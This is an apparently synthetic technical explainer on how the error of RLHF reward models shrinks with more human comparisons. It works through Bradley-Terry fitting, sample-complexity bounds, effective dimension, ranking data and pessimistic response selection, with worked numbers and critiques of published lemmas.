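# How the error of a learned reward model shrinks with more comparisons: linear rewards, Gaussian processes and neural networks

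## Reward models, comparisons and what counts as error

A reward model is a function that scores a system's response to a prompt. Engineers fit it to human judgements about which responses are better, then train the system to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through OpenAI's language models InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Since human judgements cost money and contain noise, it matters how far the fitted function is from the preferences behind the judgements, and how quickly that distance shrinks with more judgements. Theoretical papers usually give a rate of √(d/n) or d/√n for n comparisons and a reward with d features. Both rates assume a simplified reward model, and they describe different kinds of error.

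### Training on comparisons

Engineers usually start from a language model that already follows instructions, have it write several responses to each prompt, and ask people which response they prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that engineers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The engineers then replace the model's final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, a) of response a to prompt x. Training adjusts the parameters until the preferred responses tend to score above the rejected ones.

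Just before that last layer, the network has turned the prompt and response into a list of d numbers, the feature map φ(x, a). Liu and colleagues give d as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The new layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so r(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a), where θ is the list of weights. In practice, training changes φ as well as θ. Theorists mostly hold φ fixed and fit only θ. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, acknowledge that this is a simplification, since InstructGPT's features could still change during reward training.

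Freezing the network makes the reward linear in the unknown weights and the fitting problem convex, so a descent method cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. It also makes d a definite count of unknowns. If the network is not frozen, the natural count is the number of network parameters. For a network of 7 billion parameters and 100,000 comparisons, √(parameters/n) is about 265, which is useless as a bound on rewards that range over a few units. The frozen version is also used in experiments. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained linear reward heads on a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using real prompts.

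The theory also requires a bound L on the length of the feature vector φ(x, a) and a bound B on the length of θ. Every reward then lies between −LB and LB, so any two rewards differ by at most 2LB.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the logistic loss

To get from rewards to choices, nearly all of this work assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Under the model, a person prefers response a to response b with probability

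σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a coin toss, and larger gaps push the probability towards 1 without reaching it.

Liu and colleagues use as their running example a question from the PRISM dataset about who the president of South Africa is. One language model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a warning that political positions change. Suppose for illustration that there are two features, with φ = (3, 2) for the Ramaphosa answer and φ = (3, 0) for the Zuma answer, and that the current weights are θ = (1, 0.5). The rewards are then 4 and 3, a gap of 1. Since σ(1) = 0.73, the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 would choose the Ramaphosa answer.

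The logistic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the annotator picked Ramaphosa and 1.31 if Zuma. Training minimises the sum of these losses over all n comparisons. With a linear reward, the loss depends on the features only through their difference z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b), so fitting the reward is ordinary logistic regression with z as the input.

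In the example, z = (0, 2). If the annotator chose Ramaphosa, the gradient of the loss is −0.27 · z, or (0, −0.54), so a descent step raises the second weight and leaves the first unchanged. The first feature has the same value for both answers, so this comparison gives no information about its weight. Changing θ from (1, 0.5) to (−7, 0.5) changes the rewards to −20 and −21 but leaves their gap and the prediction the same.

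Comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant. When both responses always answer the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts, so Pukdee and colleagues state their result with an arbitrary function c(x) added to the reward. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself. Authors choose one of the equivalent rewards by convention, for instance the one that averages zero over some reference distribution. Any sensible measure of error must use differences in reward that don't depend on this convention.

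Some comparisons are more informative than others about the size of those differences. The information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. That factor is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.20 at a gap of 1 and below 0.007 at a gap of 5, where almost everyone gives the same answer. The bounds L and B limit the gap, and therefore how small this factor can get.

However, more data cannot correct a wrong choice model. If people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no assignment of scores reproduces their choices. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Annotators also disagree for reasons other than noise. The usual √(d/n) and d/√n bounds are derived assuming these problems are absent, so they cover only the error from having finitely many comparisons.

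### Three meanings of error

Here θ* denotes the weights that generate people's choices, and θ̂ denotes the fitted weights. Papers on reward learning use "error" for at least three different functions of θ* and θ̂, and a small value of one does not guarantee a small value of the others.

The data-weighted error is the root mean square error of the predicted reward differences on the pairs that people compared. With the data covariance Σ, the average of zzᵀ over those pairs, it is

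‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ = √((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*)).

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of order √(d/n) for this quantity. Some papers define the error with a sum over the data instead of an average. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024), for example, this makes the error larger by a factor of about √n, so comparing two bounds requires checking which definition each uses.

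We often want to know the error at one particular response, perhaps one that nobody compared with anything. This error is |(θ̂ − θ*)·v|, where v is the feature difference between that response and a reference response. Suppose the compared pairs vary along two features with variances 1 and 0.0001, and the fitted weights for those features are off by 0.05 and 2, respectively. The data-weighted error is only 0.054, but for a response that differs from the reference by one unit of the second feature, the predicted gap is wrong by 2. The two errors differ because of poor coverage, meaning that the compared pairs don't adequately span the directions that matter for the response in question.

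Pukdee and colleagues observed the effect of coverage in a synthetic experiment. They built each comparison by pairing the best of N sampled responses with an independently drawn one. A large N makes the preferred response better and widens the gap between the two, but it concentrates the comparisons on fewer pairs. With few comparisons, a large N worked better. With 131,072, N = 2 ordered test pairs correctly more often than N = 8, by up to 10 percent. This reversal did not appear on real prompts with the frozen Llama model. They suggest that coverage mattered less there because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all responses.

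The last kind of error is the reward lost by acting on the model, which is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response the model rates highest. Zhu and colleagues average this loss over prompts, while Scheid and colleagues take the loss on the worst prompt and call it simple regret. When comparisons arrive one at a time and the learner's choices along the way count toward its error, authors call the sum of the losses over n rounds the regret. Dividing it by n gives an average loss.

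Choosing a response with the fitted model can lose less reward than the model's error at a response suggests. If the model misjudges the gap between two responses by 0.4 and the true gap is 1, their order is still right and nothing is lost. If the true gap is 0.1, the order may flip, but the flip loses only 0.1. In general, the model scores its chosen response at least as high as the truly best one, so the true gap between them is at most the error in the predicted gap. But picking the highest score favours responses that the model overrates, and these tend to have poor coverage in the data. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the plain procedure loses at least 0.1 on average however many comparisons it receives, even though its data-weighted error goes to zero.

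### Two rates and their price

The formulas √(d/n) and d/√n therefore describe different quantities. The first describes the data-weighted error on a fixed set of comparisons. The second typically describes the reward lost when the bound must hold for every prompt and response, or when the learner chooses its comparisons as it goes. The second is larger by a factor of √d, so with 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is 0.1 and d/√n is 1.

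Scheid and colleagues prove that simple regret is of order d/√n when a designer chooses the pairs in advance, and that no method of choosing pairs improves on this rate in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their upper bound has a constant factor of 30 and their lower bound a factor of e⁻⁵/4, about 0.0017. With d = 100 features and n = 10,000 comparisons, the theorems therefore place the worst-case regret between 0.0017 and a number above 30, although rewards run from −1 to 1 and regret cannot exceed 2. The bounds show how the error scales with d and n, but they give almost no information about its size in a given project.

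Under any 1/√n law, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Starting from an error of 0.1 at 10,000 comparisons, a team would need 40,000 to reach 0.05 and a million to reach 0.01. The number required also grows with the number of features, d. Bringing the formula down to a target ε takes d/ε² comparisons under √(d/n) but d²/ε² under d/√n. For 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 comparisons under the first formula and a million under the second.

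### Effective dimension

Both formulas give every feature equal weight, even features that barely vary in the data. The resulting bound is pessimistic for a model with thousands of features, and there is no finite bound for a reward with infinitely many. The solution is to replace d with an effective dimension, which counts each direction in feature space only to the extent that the data can resolve it.

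The count depends on regularisation. A regularised fit adds a penalty of strength λ on the squared length of θ, which pulls the weights towards zero. The data determine the weight in directions where the variance of the compared pairs is much larger than λ, and the penalty holds it near zero where the variance is much smaller. A direction with variance s therefore counts as s/(s + λ), and the effective dimension is the sum of these fractions, or in matrix form tr(Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹).

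If three directions have variances 1, 0.1 and 0.001 and λ = 0.01, they count as 0.99, 0.91 and 0.09, or about 2 in total. Lowering λ to 0.0001 raises the total to 2.91, because the weakest direction's variance is now ten times λ. With no penalty, the total is 3. Analysts usually let λ fall as n grows, so the effective dimension rises slowly with the amount of data.

Statisticians call the same quantity the degrees of freedom of a ridge regression. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) divides it by the number of directions to get the fraction of them resolved at scale λ, which would be about two thirds in the example. Banerjee (2025), in *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth*, traces its use in learning theory to work by Caponnetto and De Vito in 2007, but reserves the name "effective dimension" for a related measure built from logarithms of the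 variances. Two papers may therefore report different quantities under that name.

The sum can stay finite even with infinitely many directions if their variances fall fast enough. If the j-th largest variance is at most a constant times j^(−p), with p above 1, the effective dimension grows no faster than λ^(−1/p) as λ shrinks. *Infinite-Dimensional Spherical Kernel ridge Regression* (2026) proves this by counting each of the first J directions as 1, bounding each later direction by its variance divided by λ, and choosing J to balance the two parts. For p = 2, dividing the penalty λ by 100 raises this bound only tenfold.

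Even when the effective dimension is low, the comparisons still need to cover the directions in which responses differ. The direction that counted as 0.09 adds little to the data-weighted error, but its fitted weight stays close to zero almost whatever its true weight is. If a response differs from the others mainly in that direction, its score barely reflects how much better or worse it is.

Some theoretical analyses assume that the compared pairs were collected beforehand, while others let the learner choose each pair based on earlier answers. The analyses also differ in the reward functions they allow, which may be weighted sums of known features, smooth functions with no finite list of features, or neural networks that learn their own features.

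## A fixed set of comparisons and a linear reward

The simplest case for theory is a team that already holds n pairs of responses with one human label each, and a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. The labels have no influence on which pairs the team collects, so the only randomness is in the annotators' choices. For this case, Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues bounds the error of the fitted weights θ̂. With probability at least 1 − δ,

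‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

The fit minimises the logistic loss over all weight vectors of length at most B. C is an unspecified constant, and λ can be any positive number. The left side is the data-weighted error with λ added to the variance in every direction, so it is at least as large as the data-weighted error. γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward gaps. Its inverse, κ = 1/γ, is the curvature constant, and whether the bound is informative depends largely on it.

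### Deriving the bound

The proof compares the size of the gradient that random labels produce in the loss at the true weights with the curvature of the loss there. It is easiest to follow when λ = 0 and Σ is invertible.

Let z be the feature difference of a pair, p = σ(θ*·z) the true probability that the annotator picks the first response, and y the label, 1 if the annotator did pick it and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the average loss at θ* is

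g = −(average of (y − p)z over the n pairs).

Each y − p has mean zero and variance p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. The labels are independent, so the covariance of g is at most Σ/(4n). If we rescale the features so that the compared pairs have variance 1 in every direction, g has variance at most 1/(4n) in each of d directions. Its squared length on that scale, gᵀΣ⁻¹g, therefore averages at most d/(4n), which depends on the number of features but not on their variances. This bound requires some weighted sum of the features to equal the true reward. Otherwise, no θ gives every y − p mean zero, and more data does not remove the resulting error.

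The curvature of the loss at weights θ is the average of σ′(θ·z)zzᵀ, with σ′(t) = 1/(2 + e^t + e^(−t)). If no reward gap exceeds R, σ′ is at least γ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)), and the curvature is at least γΣ. Write Δ = θ̂ − θ*. Between θ* and θ̂, the slope of the loss in the direction of Δ must then rise by at least γ‖Δ‖²_Σ. At θ̂ that slope cannot be positive, since otherwise a small step back towards θ* would lower the loss and θ̂ would not be the minimiser. At θ* it must therefore have been at most −γ‖Δ‖²_Σ, which gives

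γ‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −g·Δ ≤ √(gᵀΣ⁻¹g) · ‖Δ‖_Σ.

The second inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. Dividing by γ‖Δ‖_Σ and taking the root mean square over repeated labellings of the same pairs leaves

‖Δ‖_Σ ≤ κ√(d/(4n)).

Zhu and colleagues compare the values of the loss at θ* and θ̂ instead of its slopes. Their expansion of the loss is missing a factor of 1/2, but this doesn't matter because C can absorb it.

A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ for a single dataset is a little larger than this average. Zhu and colleagues obtain it from a tail inequality by Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, which in effect replaces d with d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ). For 64 features, that expression is 98 at 95 percent confidence and 120 at 99.9 percent. The error bound scales with its square root, so it grows by 24 and 37 percent. Because the pairs do not depend on the labels, the lemma needs only one application of the inequality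 and avoids a logarithmic factor that appears in similar results for learners that choose pairs as they go.

The lemma also requires the entries of θ to sum to zero. That condition fixes the arbitrary constant when every response has its own feature, but the derivation does not use it.

### The price of large reward gaps

With d = 64 and n = 10,000, √(d/n) is 0.08 and the bound κ√(d/(4n)) is 0.04κ. The factor κ grows exponentially with the largest gap R.

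| Largest gap R | Chance that the better response wins at that gap | κ | Bound at n = 10,000 | Comparisons for a bound of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 0.20 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 0.38 | 36,000 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 0.89 | 196,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 6.0 | 9 million |

A model that gives every response the same reward predicts a gap of zero for every pair, so its error is at most R. At R = 1, the bound of 0.20 is well below this model's maximum error of 1. At R = 5, the bound of 6.0 is above the maximum of 5, so 10,000 comparisons don't guarantee any improvement on the constant model.

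The lemma as printed understates this. It gives γ as 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)), which would be right if no reward gap could exceed LB, but the gap can reach 2LB. The proof in the paper's appendix and the paper's corresponding theorem for rankings both use 2LB, so the lemma is misstated but its proof is sound. The unspecified constant C cannot account for the difference, because the difference depends on L and B. With LB = 2.5, the printed formula gives κ = 14 and the correct one gives 150.

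Part of the bound's exponential growth with R comes from the proof technique. The proof assumes that every label has both the maximum noise, which occurs at a gap of 0, and the minimum curvature, which occurs at a gap of R, but no single comparison has both. Under the standard theory of maximum likelihood, the squared error is tr(ΣH⁻¹)/n when n is large, where H is the curvature at θ*. This is at most κd/n, so the error is at most √(κd/n), which is 0.18 at R = 1 and 0.98 at R = 5.

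That removes about half of the exponent, but large gaps still increase the number of comparisons needed, because annotators rarely choose the worse response. If every compared pair had a gap of 5, they would choose it only about 67 times in 10,000 comparisons, and the estimates of 64 weights would depend on those 67 labels. Even the large-sample formula is unreliable with so few. Collecting pairs of similar quality avoids the problem, and some methods that choose pairs adaptively keep κ out of the leading term.

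The problem is worse when annotators compare whole sequences of actions. Zhu and colleagues extend the lemma to that case by adding up the features over all H steps. The possible gap then grows in proportion to H, and κ grows exponentially with H. Five steps that can each contribute a gap of 1 add up to a gap of 5, as in the last row of the table.

### Regularisation and the effective dimension

With λ above zero, the same argument works even if Σ is not invertible. We now measure the noise by gᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹g. A direction with variance s contributes at most s/(s + λ) times 1/(4n) to the average noise, so the total is at most the effective dimension, tr(Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹), divided by 4n. Zhu and colleagues reach this trace in their proof and then replace it with its upper bound, d. Keeping the trace gives a much better bound when many features barely vary.

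The price is a bias. The loss need not curve at all in directions that the pairs do not cover, so the proof has to supply the missing λ‖Δ‖² from the limit on the weights. Both θ̂ and θ* have length at most B, so ‖Δ‖ is at most 2B, and adding γλ‖Δ‖² ≤ 4γλB² to both sides of the earlier inequality gives

γ‖Δ‖²_{Σ+λI} ≤ √(gᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹g) · ‖Δ‖_{Σ+λI} + 4γλB².

Solving for ‖Δ‖_{Σ+λI} gives

‖Δ‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ κ√(effective dimension/(4n)) + 2√λ·B.

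In the lemma, λ appears only in the analysis, not in the fit. Adding a penalty of (γλ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss reduces the bias term to √λ·B.

For example, suppose there are 4,096 features, the width of LLaMA 7B, and the compared pairs have variance 1/j² in the j-th direction. With λ = 0.0001, the first direction counts almost fully, the hundredth counts as a half and the last counts as 0.0006. The effective dimension is about 154. For n = 100,000, the square root of dimension over n is 0.04 with the effective dimension, compared with 0.20 with all 4,096.

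The choice of λ sets the balance between noise and bias. If every feature difference has length 1.28 and B = 0.75, all gaps stay below 1 and κ is at most 5.1.

| λ | Effective dimension | Noise term | Bias term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15 | 0.031 | 0.150 | 0.181 |
| 0.001 | 49 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.104 |
| 0.0001 | 154 | 0.100 | 0.015 | 0.115 |
| 0.000001 | 1,331 | 0.293 | 0.002 | 0.295 |
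| 0 | 4,096 | 0.515 | 0 | 0.515 |

Predicting equal rewards for everything has an error of at most 0.75 here, so the bound with all 4,096 features is barely useful, while the one with λ near 0.001 is informative. Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n) as a nearly optimal choice for their lemma. In this example, that λ is about 1.9, which is larger than the variance in any direction and makes the bias term alone exceed 0.75. Their choice suits a bound that counts every feature fully, but it is far too large when the variances fall quickly.

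Regularisation also changes how fast the bound falls. In this example the effective dimension grows as 1/√λ, and the best λ shrinks as n^(−2/3). The bound then falls as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons rather than four. Once λ approaches the smallest variance, about 0.00000006, all the features count towards the effective dimension and the bound falls as 1/√n again.

Whether language-model features behave like this has to be measured. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional manifold, but they give no measurements. Even if they are right, a curved low-dimensional manifold can extend in many linear directions, so the effective dimension could still be large.

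### Why √(d/n) cannot be improved in general

Zhu and colleagues state that the dependence on d and n in their lemma is optimal, citing a 2015 lower bound by Nihar Shah and colleagues in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. Shah and colleagues study d items with no shared features, such as players in a tournament, each with its own score. Fang and colleagues credit them with minimax bounds, which give the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve. Shah and colleagues' problem is a special case of the linear reward, in which the feature vector of item j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. A guarantee that covers all linear rewards therefore cannot be better than the best possible guarantee for separate items.

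A standard argument shows where such a limit comes from. We again rescale the features so that the compared pairs have variance 1 in each of d uncorrelated directions, and we assume the true weight in each direction is either ε or −ε. Flipping one sign changes the predicted gaps by 2ε in root mean square. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily two distributions can be told apart from data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, changing a gap by t produces a divergence of at most t²/8 between the old and new distributions of one label, so flipping one sign produces a divergence of at most nε²/2 over n labels.

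With ε = 1/√n this is 1/2, so any method guesses the sign wrong at least a quarter of the time, averaged over the two possible signs. Each wrong sign adds at least ε² = 1/n to the squared error. Over d directions, the squared error averages at least d/(4n), so for some choice of signs the error is at least √(d/(4n)). The argument requires n to be large enough that all these candidate weights are within the length limit B.

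For 64 features and 10,000 comparisons, the lower bound is 0.04. The upper bound is κ times this, or 0.20 for gaps within 1, so the two bounds depend on d and n in the same way and differ by exactly the factor κ. The lower bound is consistent with the effective dimension because it uses weights that are very large in directions with little variance, which a fixed B rules out unless n is huge.

For separate items, Σ is 1/n times the Laplacian matrix of the comparison graph, which has a node for each item and a link for each compared pair. As Fang and colleagues explain, measuring error with this matrix gives cleaner results because it takes the shape of the graph into account. But this measure can also hide a serious weakness in the data. For example, if 10,000 comparisons of 64 items of nearly equal quality are spread evenly over all possible pairs, the standard error of every gap is about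 0.16. If the comparisons instead link the items in a chain, with about 159 comparisons between each item and the next, the gap between neighbours has the same standard error, and the data-weighted error is also the same. But the gap between the two ends of the chain is the sum of 63 neighbouring gaps, and its standard error is 1.26.

### Rankings of several responses

Annotators often rank K responses to a prompt instead of comparing two. Zhu and colleagues model this with the Plackett–Luce model, in which the annotator ranks a response first with probability proportional to e^r, then chooses among the rest in the same way until all K are ranked. For K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

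An engineer can fit the reward by maximising the probability of the whole ranking. InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and trained on these as separate comparisons. The pairs are not independent, because a ranking that puts a above b and b above c always puts a above c. Fang and colleagues describe such a fit as a quasi-likelihood method. The fit still converges to the right weights because each pair, taken alone, follows the Bradley-Terry model.

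With many rankings, the full likelihood has smaller variance than the split fit, as maximum likelihood estimators generally do, even though its proven bound is larger. For the split fit, Zhu and colleagues prove the same bound as in Lemma 3.1, with n now counting rankings. Their bound for the full likelihood is larger by a factor of K², where K is the number of responses in each ranking, and has a worse exponential constant. They attribute this to a loose analysis.

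The advantage is easy to calculate when the responses are equally good and the model generates them independently. A ranking of K responses then carries as much information as 2(K − H) separate comparisons under the full likelihood, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. After splitting, it carries as much as 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) comparisons.

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in separate comparisons, full likelihood | Worth after splitting |
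|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs wastes about 6 percent of the information in a ranking of four responses and 12 percent in a ranking of nine. Counting the pairs as independent data would be a larger mistake. A team with 10,000 rankings of nine responses has 360,000 pairs, but the error will be roughly that of 108,000 independent comparisons. The proven bounds don't reflect the gain from using rankings, because they treat a ranking as no better than a single comparison.

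Simulations by Zhu and colleagues agree with the large-sample theory. They drew features and true weights from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, simulated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and fitted the weights both ways. Both errors shrank with more rankings. The full likelihood gave the smaller error, and the gap was wider with nine responses than with four. However, people may not rank that many responses reliably. The paper restricts its theory to small K and cites advice to ask for preferences among no more than seven options.

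They also simulated between 10 and 500 pairwise comparisons in the four-response example where the plain procedure keeps losing reward, repeating each sample size 100 times. The data-weighted error fell as the lemma predicts, but the response that the model rated highest did not improve. Both simulations have too few features to test how the error depends on d, and neither varies the size of the reward gaps to test how it depends on κ.

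### A bound with explicit constants

Since C is unspecified, Lemma 3.1 does not by itself yield a number. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a bound with every constant written out and claim that it is tighter. For a linear reward, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖Δ‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ κ · ((λ + α)/α) · √((d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ))/n),

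where α is the smallest variance of the compared pairs in any direction.

For linear rewards, Chen and colleagues gain an explicit constant over the bound by Zhu and colleagues, but no improvement in rate. Chen and colleagues' claim to a tighter bound assumes that λ stays fixed as n grows, in which case the term λB² in the earlier bound never vanishes, while the new bound goes to zero. But λ can be chosen freely in Lemma 3.1. Zhu and colleagues note that it can be zero when Σ is invertible, which is the same condition as α > 0, and otherwise suggest a value that shrinks as 1/n. With either choice, their bound also falls as 1/√n.

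The constant is valid because two errors in the proof cancel. The proof omits the same factor of 1/2 as the earlier one, and including that factor would double the result. But the proof also overstates the spread of the label noise by a factor of two. For 64 features and 10,000 comparisons at 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 0.51 if gaps stay within 1 and 15 if they reach 5. Comparing slopes, as in the derivation above, and using the correct spread would halve both numbers.

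The condition α > 0 requires at least as many comparisons as features, and it makes the bound depend heavily on the weakest direction. In the example with 4,096 features, α is about 0.00000006, so setting λ = 0.0001 multiplies the bound by about 1,700. The bound is smallest at λ = 0, where every feature counts fully, but it is still 1.06. That is worse than the 0.75 from predicting equal rewards, while the bound with the effective dimension is 0.13 at the same confidence.

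Chen and colleagues also give a second version, which they call computable because it uses a covariance matrix at the fitted weights instead of the unknown true weights. This matters when the reward is nonlinear, because the gradients that replace the features then depend on the weights. With a linear reward, the two matrices are identical, and the first version is already computable given a limit on the reward gaps. The second version is also much looser. For 64 features, 10,000 comparisons and reward gaps of at most 1, it is never below about 13.

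Chen and colleagues' theorem adds more for nonlinear rewards. Zhu and colleagues have a nonlinear version of Lemma 3.1, but it contains a term that remains however many comparisons there are, and they leave removing it as an open problem. Chen and colleagues remove it, provided that α > 0 and B is below a limit. Even with unlimited data and the best choice of λ, that limit is of order α/d, and α itself cannot exceed a constant divided by d. If the limits on the reward's derivatives stay the same, the permitted B therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/d². With a hundred times as many parameters, it is at least about 10,000 times smaller. The theorem covers small models whose weights are confined to a small region. It does not apply to a network with more parameters than comparisons, because α is then zero.

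Their experiment uses a model of suitable size, with 84 parameters, on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. They generated 10,000 preferences from the task's known reward and trained on 100 of them. Then they added 50 trajectories, chosen either at random or to raise α as much as possible. Accuracy on all 10,000 preferences was 73 percent at the start, 77 percent after the random additions and 96 percent after the selected ones. They report no spread over repeated runs for these figures. These results support the advice to collect pairs in poorly covered directions, but they provide little evidence about the bound. With 84 features and 150 comparisons, the linear formula gives at least 3.7, even with κ at its minimum of 4, while the reward learned from the selected data had a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward.

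## Choosing responses with a reward learned from fixed data

When a team chooses responses using weights θ̂ fitted to a fixed set of comparisons, the reward it loses depends on both the error of the fit and how it chooses. The simplest rule is to pick the response with the highest score. A pessimistic rule first lowers each score by its uncertainty. Developers of language models usually train a policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and penalise it for moving away from a reference policy.

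### Picking the highest score

Let a* be the best response to a prompt and â the one with the highest fitted score. Recall that the loss is at most the error in the predicted gap between them. With Δ = θ̂ − θ*, Cauchy–Schwarz gives

loss ≤ |Δ·(φ(a*) − φ(â))| ≤ ‖Δ‖_Σ · ‖φ(a*) − φ(â)‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

The first factor is the data-weighted error, which shrinks as √(d/n). The second factor is large when the compared pairs give little information about the gap between a* and â. Nobody knows in advance which response the model will overrate, so the bound is useful only if the data cover every response that might be chosen.

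The four-response example in Theorem 3.9 of Zhu and colleagues has this weakness. It has one prompt, and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is always zero, and its weight is there only to make the weights sum to zero. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃.

| Response | Features | True reward | Score if a₂ beats a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
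| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The comparisons between a₁ and a₂ determine the second weight accurately, but the first weight depends on one label. With probability σ(−1) = 0.27, the annotator prefers a₂ to a₃. The fit then makes the first weight as large as the length limit B = 2 permits, about 1.36 when n is large. With the resulting scores, shown in the last column, the model picks a₁ and loses 1.0, and further comparisons of a₁ with a₂ do not help. The data-weighted error is only about 0.03 at n = 10,000, because the first feature varies in one of the 10,000 pairs.

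Zhu and colleagues state that the average loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, but one step of their proof assumes n > 500. The theorem is still correct, and the constant can be larger. Whenever the first weight is positive, a₁ outscores a₄ and a₂ outscores a₃, so the model picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. After a misleading label, the first weight is positive unless a₁ wins so many of its comparisons with a₂ that the second weight uses up the length limit. The chance of that is highest at n = 7, where it takes six wins in a row and has a probability of about 2 percent. The average loss is therefore at least 0.26 for every n above 1.

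The example works only because the team compares a₂ and a₃ just once, however large n grows. If the team compared them 100 times, the chance that a₂ won at least half the comparisons would be below 1 in 100,000. Zhu and colleagues connect the example to overoptimisation, which Gao and colleagues observed in experiments in 2022, when the true reward first rose and then fell as training pushed the learned score up.

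### Subtracting the uncertainty

Pessimism replaces each score by a lower confidence bound. Let U be a high-probability bound on the data-weighted error ‖Δ‖_{Σ+λI}, and let v be a fixed reference vector in feature space. The pessimistic score of response a is

s(a) = θ̂·(φ(a) − v) − U·w(a), with w(a) = ‖φ(a) − v‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}.

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the fitted score of a relative to v is wrong by at most U·w(a). So s(a) is never above the true value r(a) = θ*·(φ(a) − v), and never more than 2U·w(a) below it. If â now denotes the response with the highest pessimistic score, then

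r(â) ≥ s(â) ≥ s(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2U·w(a*).

The loss is therefore at most 2UΛ, where the coverage factor Λ is w(a*). Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues is this bound with the 2 absorbed into an unspecified constant. The bound no longer depends on the coverage of â. A poorly covered response may still have a high fitted score, but the rule subtracts a large amount from it.

In the four-response example with v = 0, w is about √n for a₁ and a₂ and about 1 for a₄. The length limit keeps the compared gaps below 1.64, so κ is 7.3. With two weights to learn, U is then about 13/√n at 95 percent confidence. The rule therefore subtracts about 13 from the scores of a₁ and a₂ at every n, but only about 13/√n from the score of a₄. It picks a₃, losing 0.1, until n reaches about 17,000, and then switches to a₄. With high probability it never picks a₁ or a₂.

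The coverage factor Λ also explains the gap between the standard errors in the earlier example with 64 items, which were 1.26 for comparisons in a chain and 0.16 for comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. If v is at one end of the chain and the best item is at the other, Λ is 63. With the even spread, Λ is 7.9 for any two items. Both Λ and the standard error are about 8 times larger for the chain.

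The coverage factor Λ is about √d for a typical compared pair, because zᵀΣ⁻¹z averages exactly d over the data. Substituting Λ = √d into the rate Λ√(d/n) gives d/√n, the larger of the two rates usually quoted for reward learning. With 64 features, 10,000 comparisons and reward gaps of at most 1, U is 0.25 at 95 percent confidence. Setting Λ = √64 = 8 then gives a loss bound of 4, which is uninformative because no choice can lose more than 1. The bound falls below 1 only after about 160,000 comparisons.

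Λ can be much smaller with many prompts, because Zhu and colleagues average the features of the best responses over prompts before measuring their distance from v. Differences that point in unrelated directions on different prompts then partly cancel. However, the penalty applies to a policy's average features, so a team has to optimise the choices on all prompts together, which takes more computation. Zhu and colleagues also note that it may not be possible to implement the method directly when the reward is a neural network.

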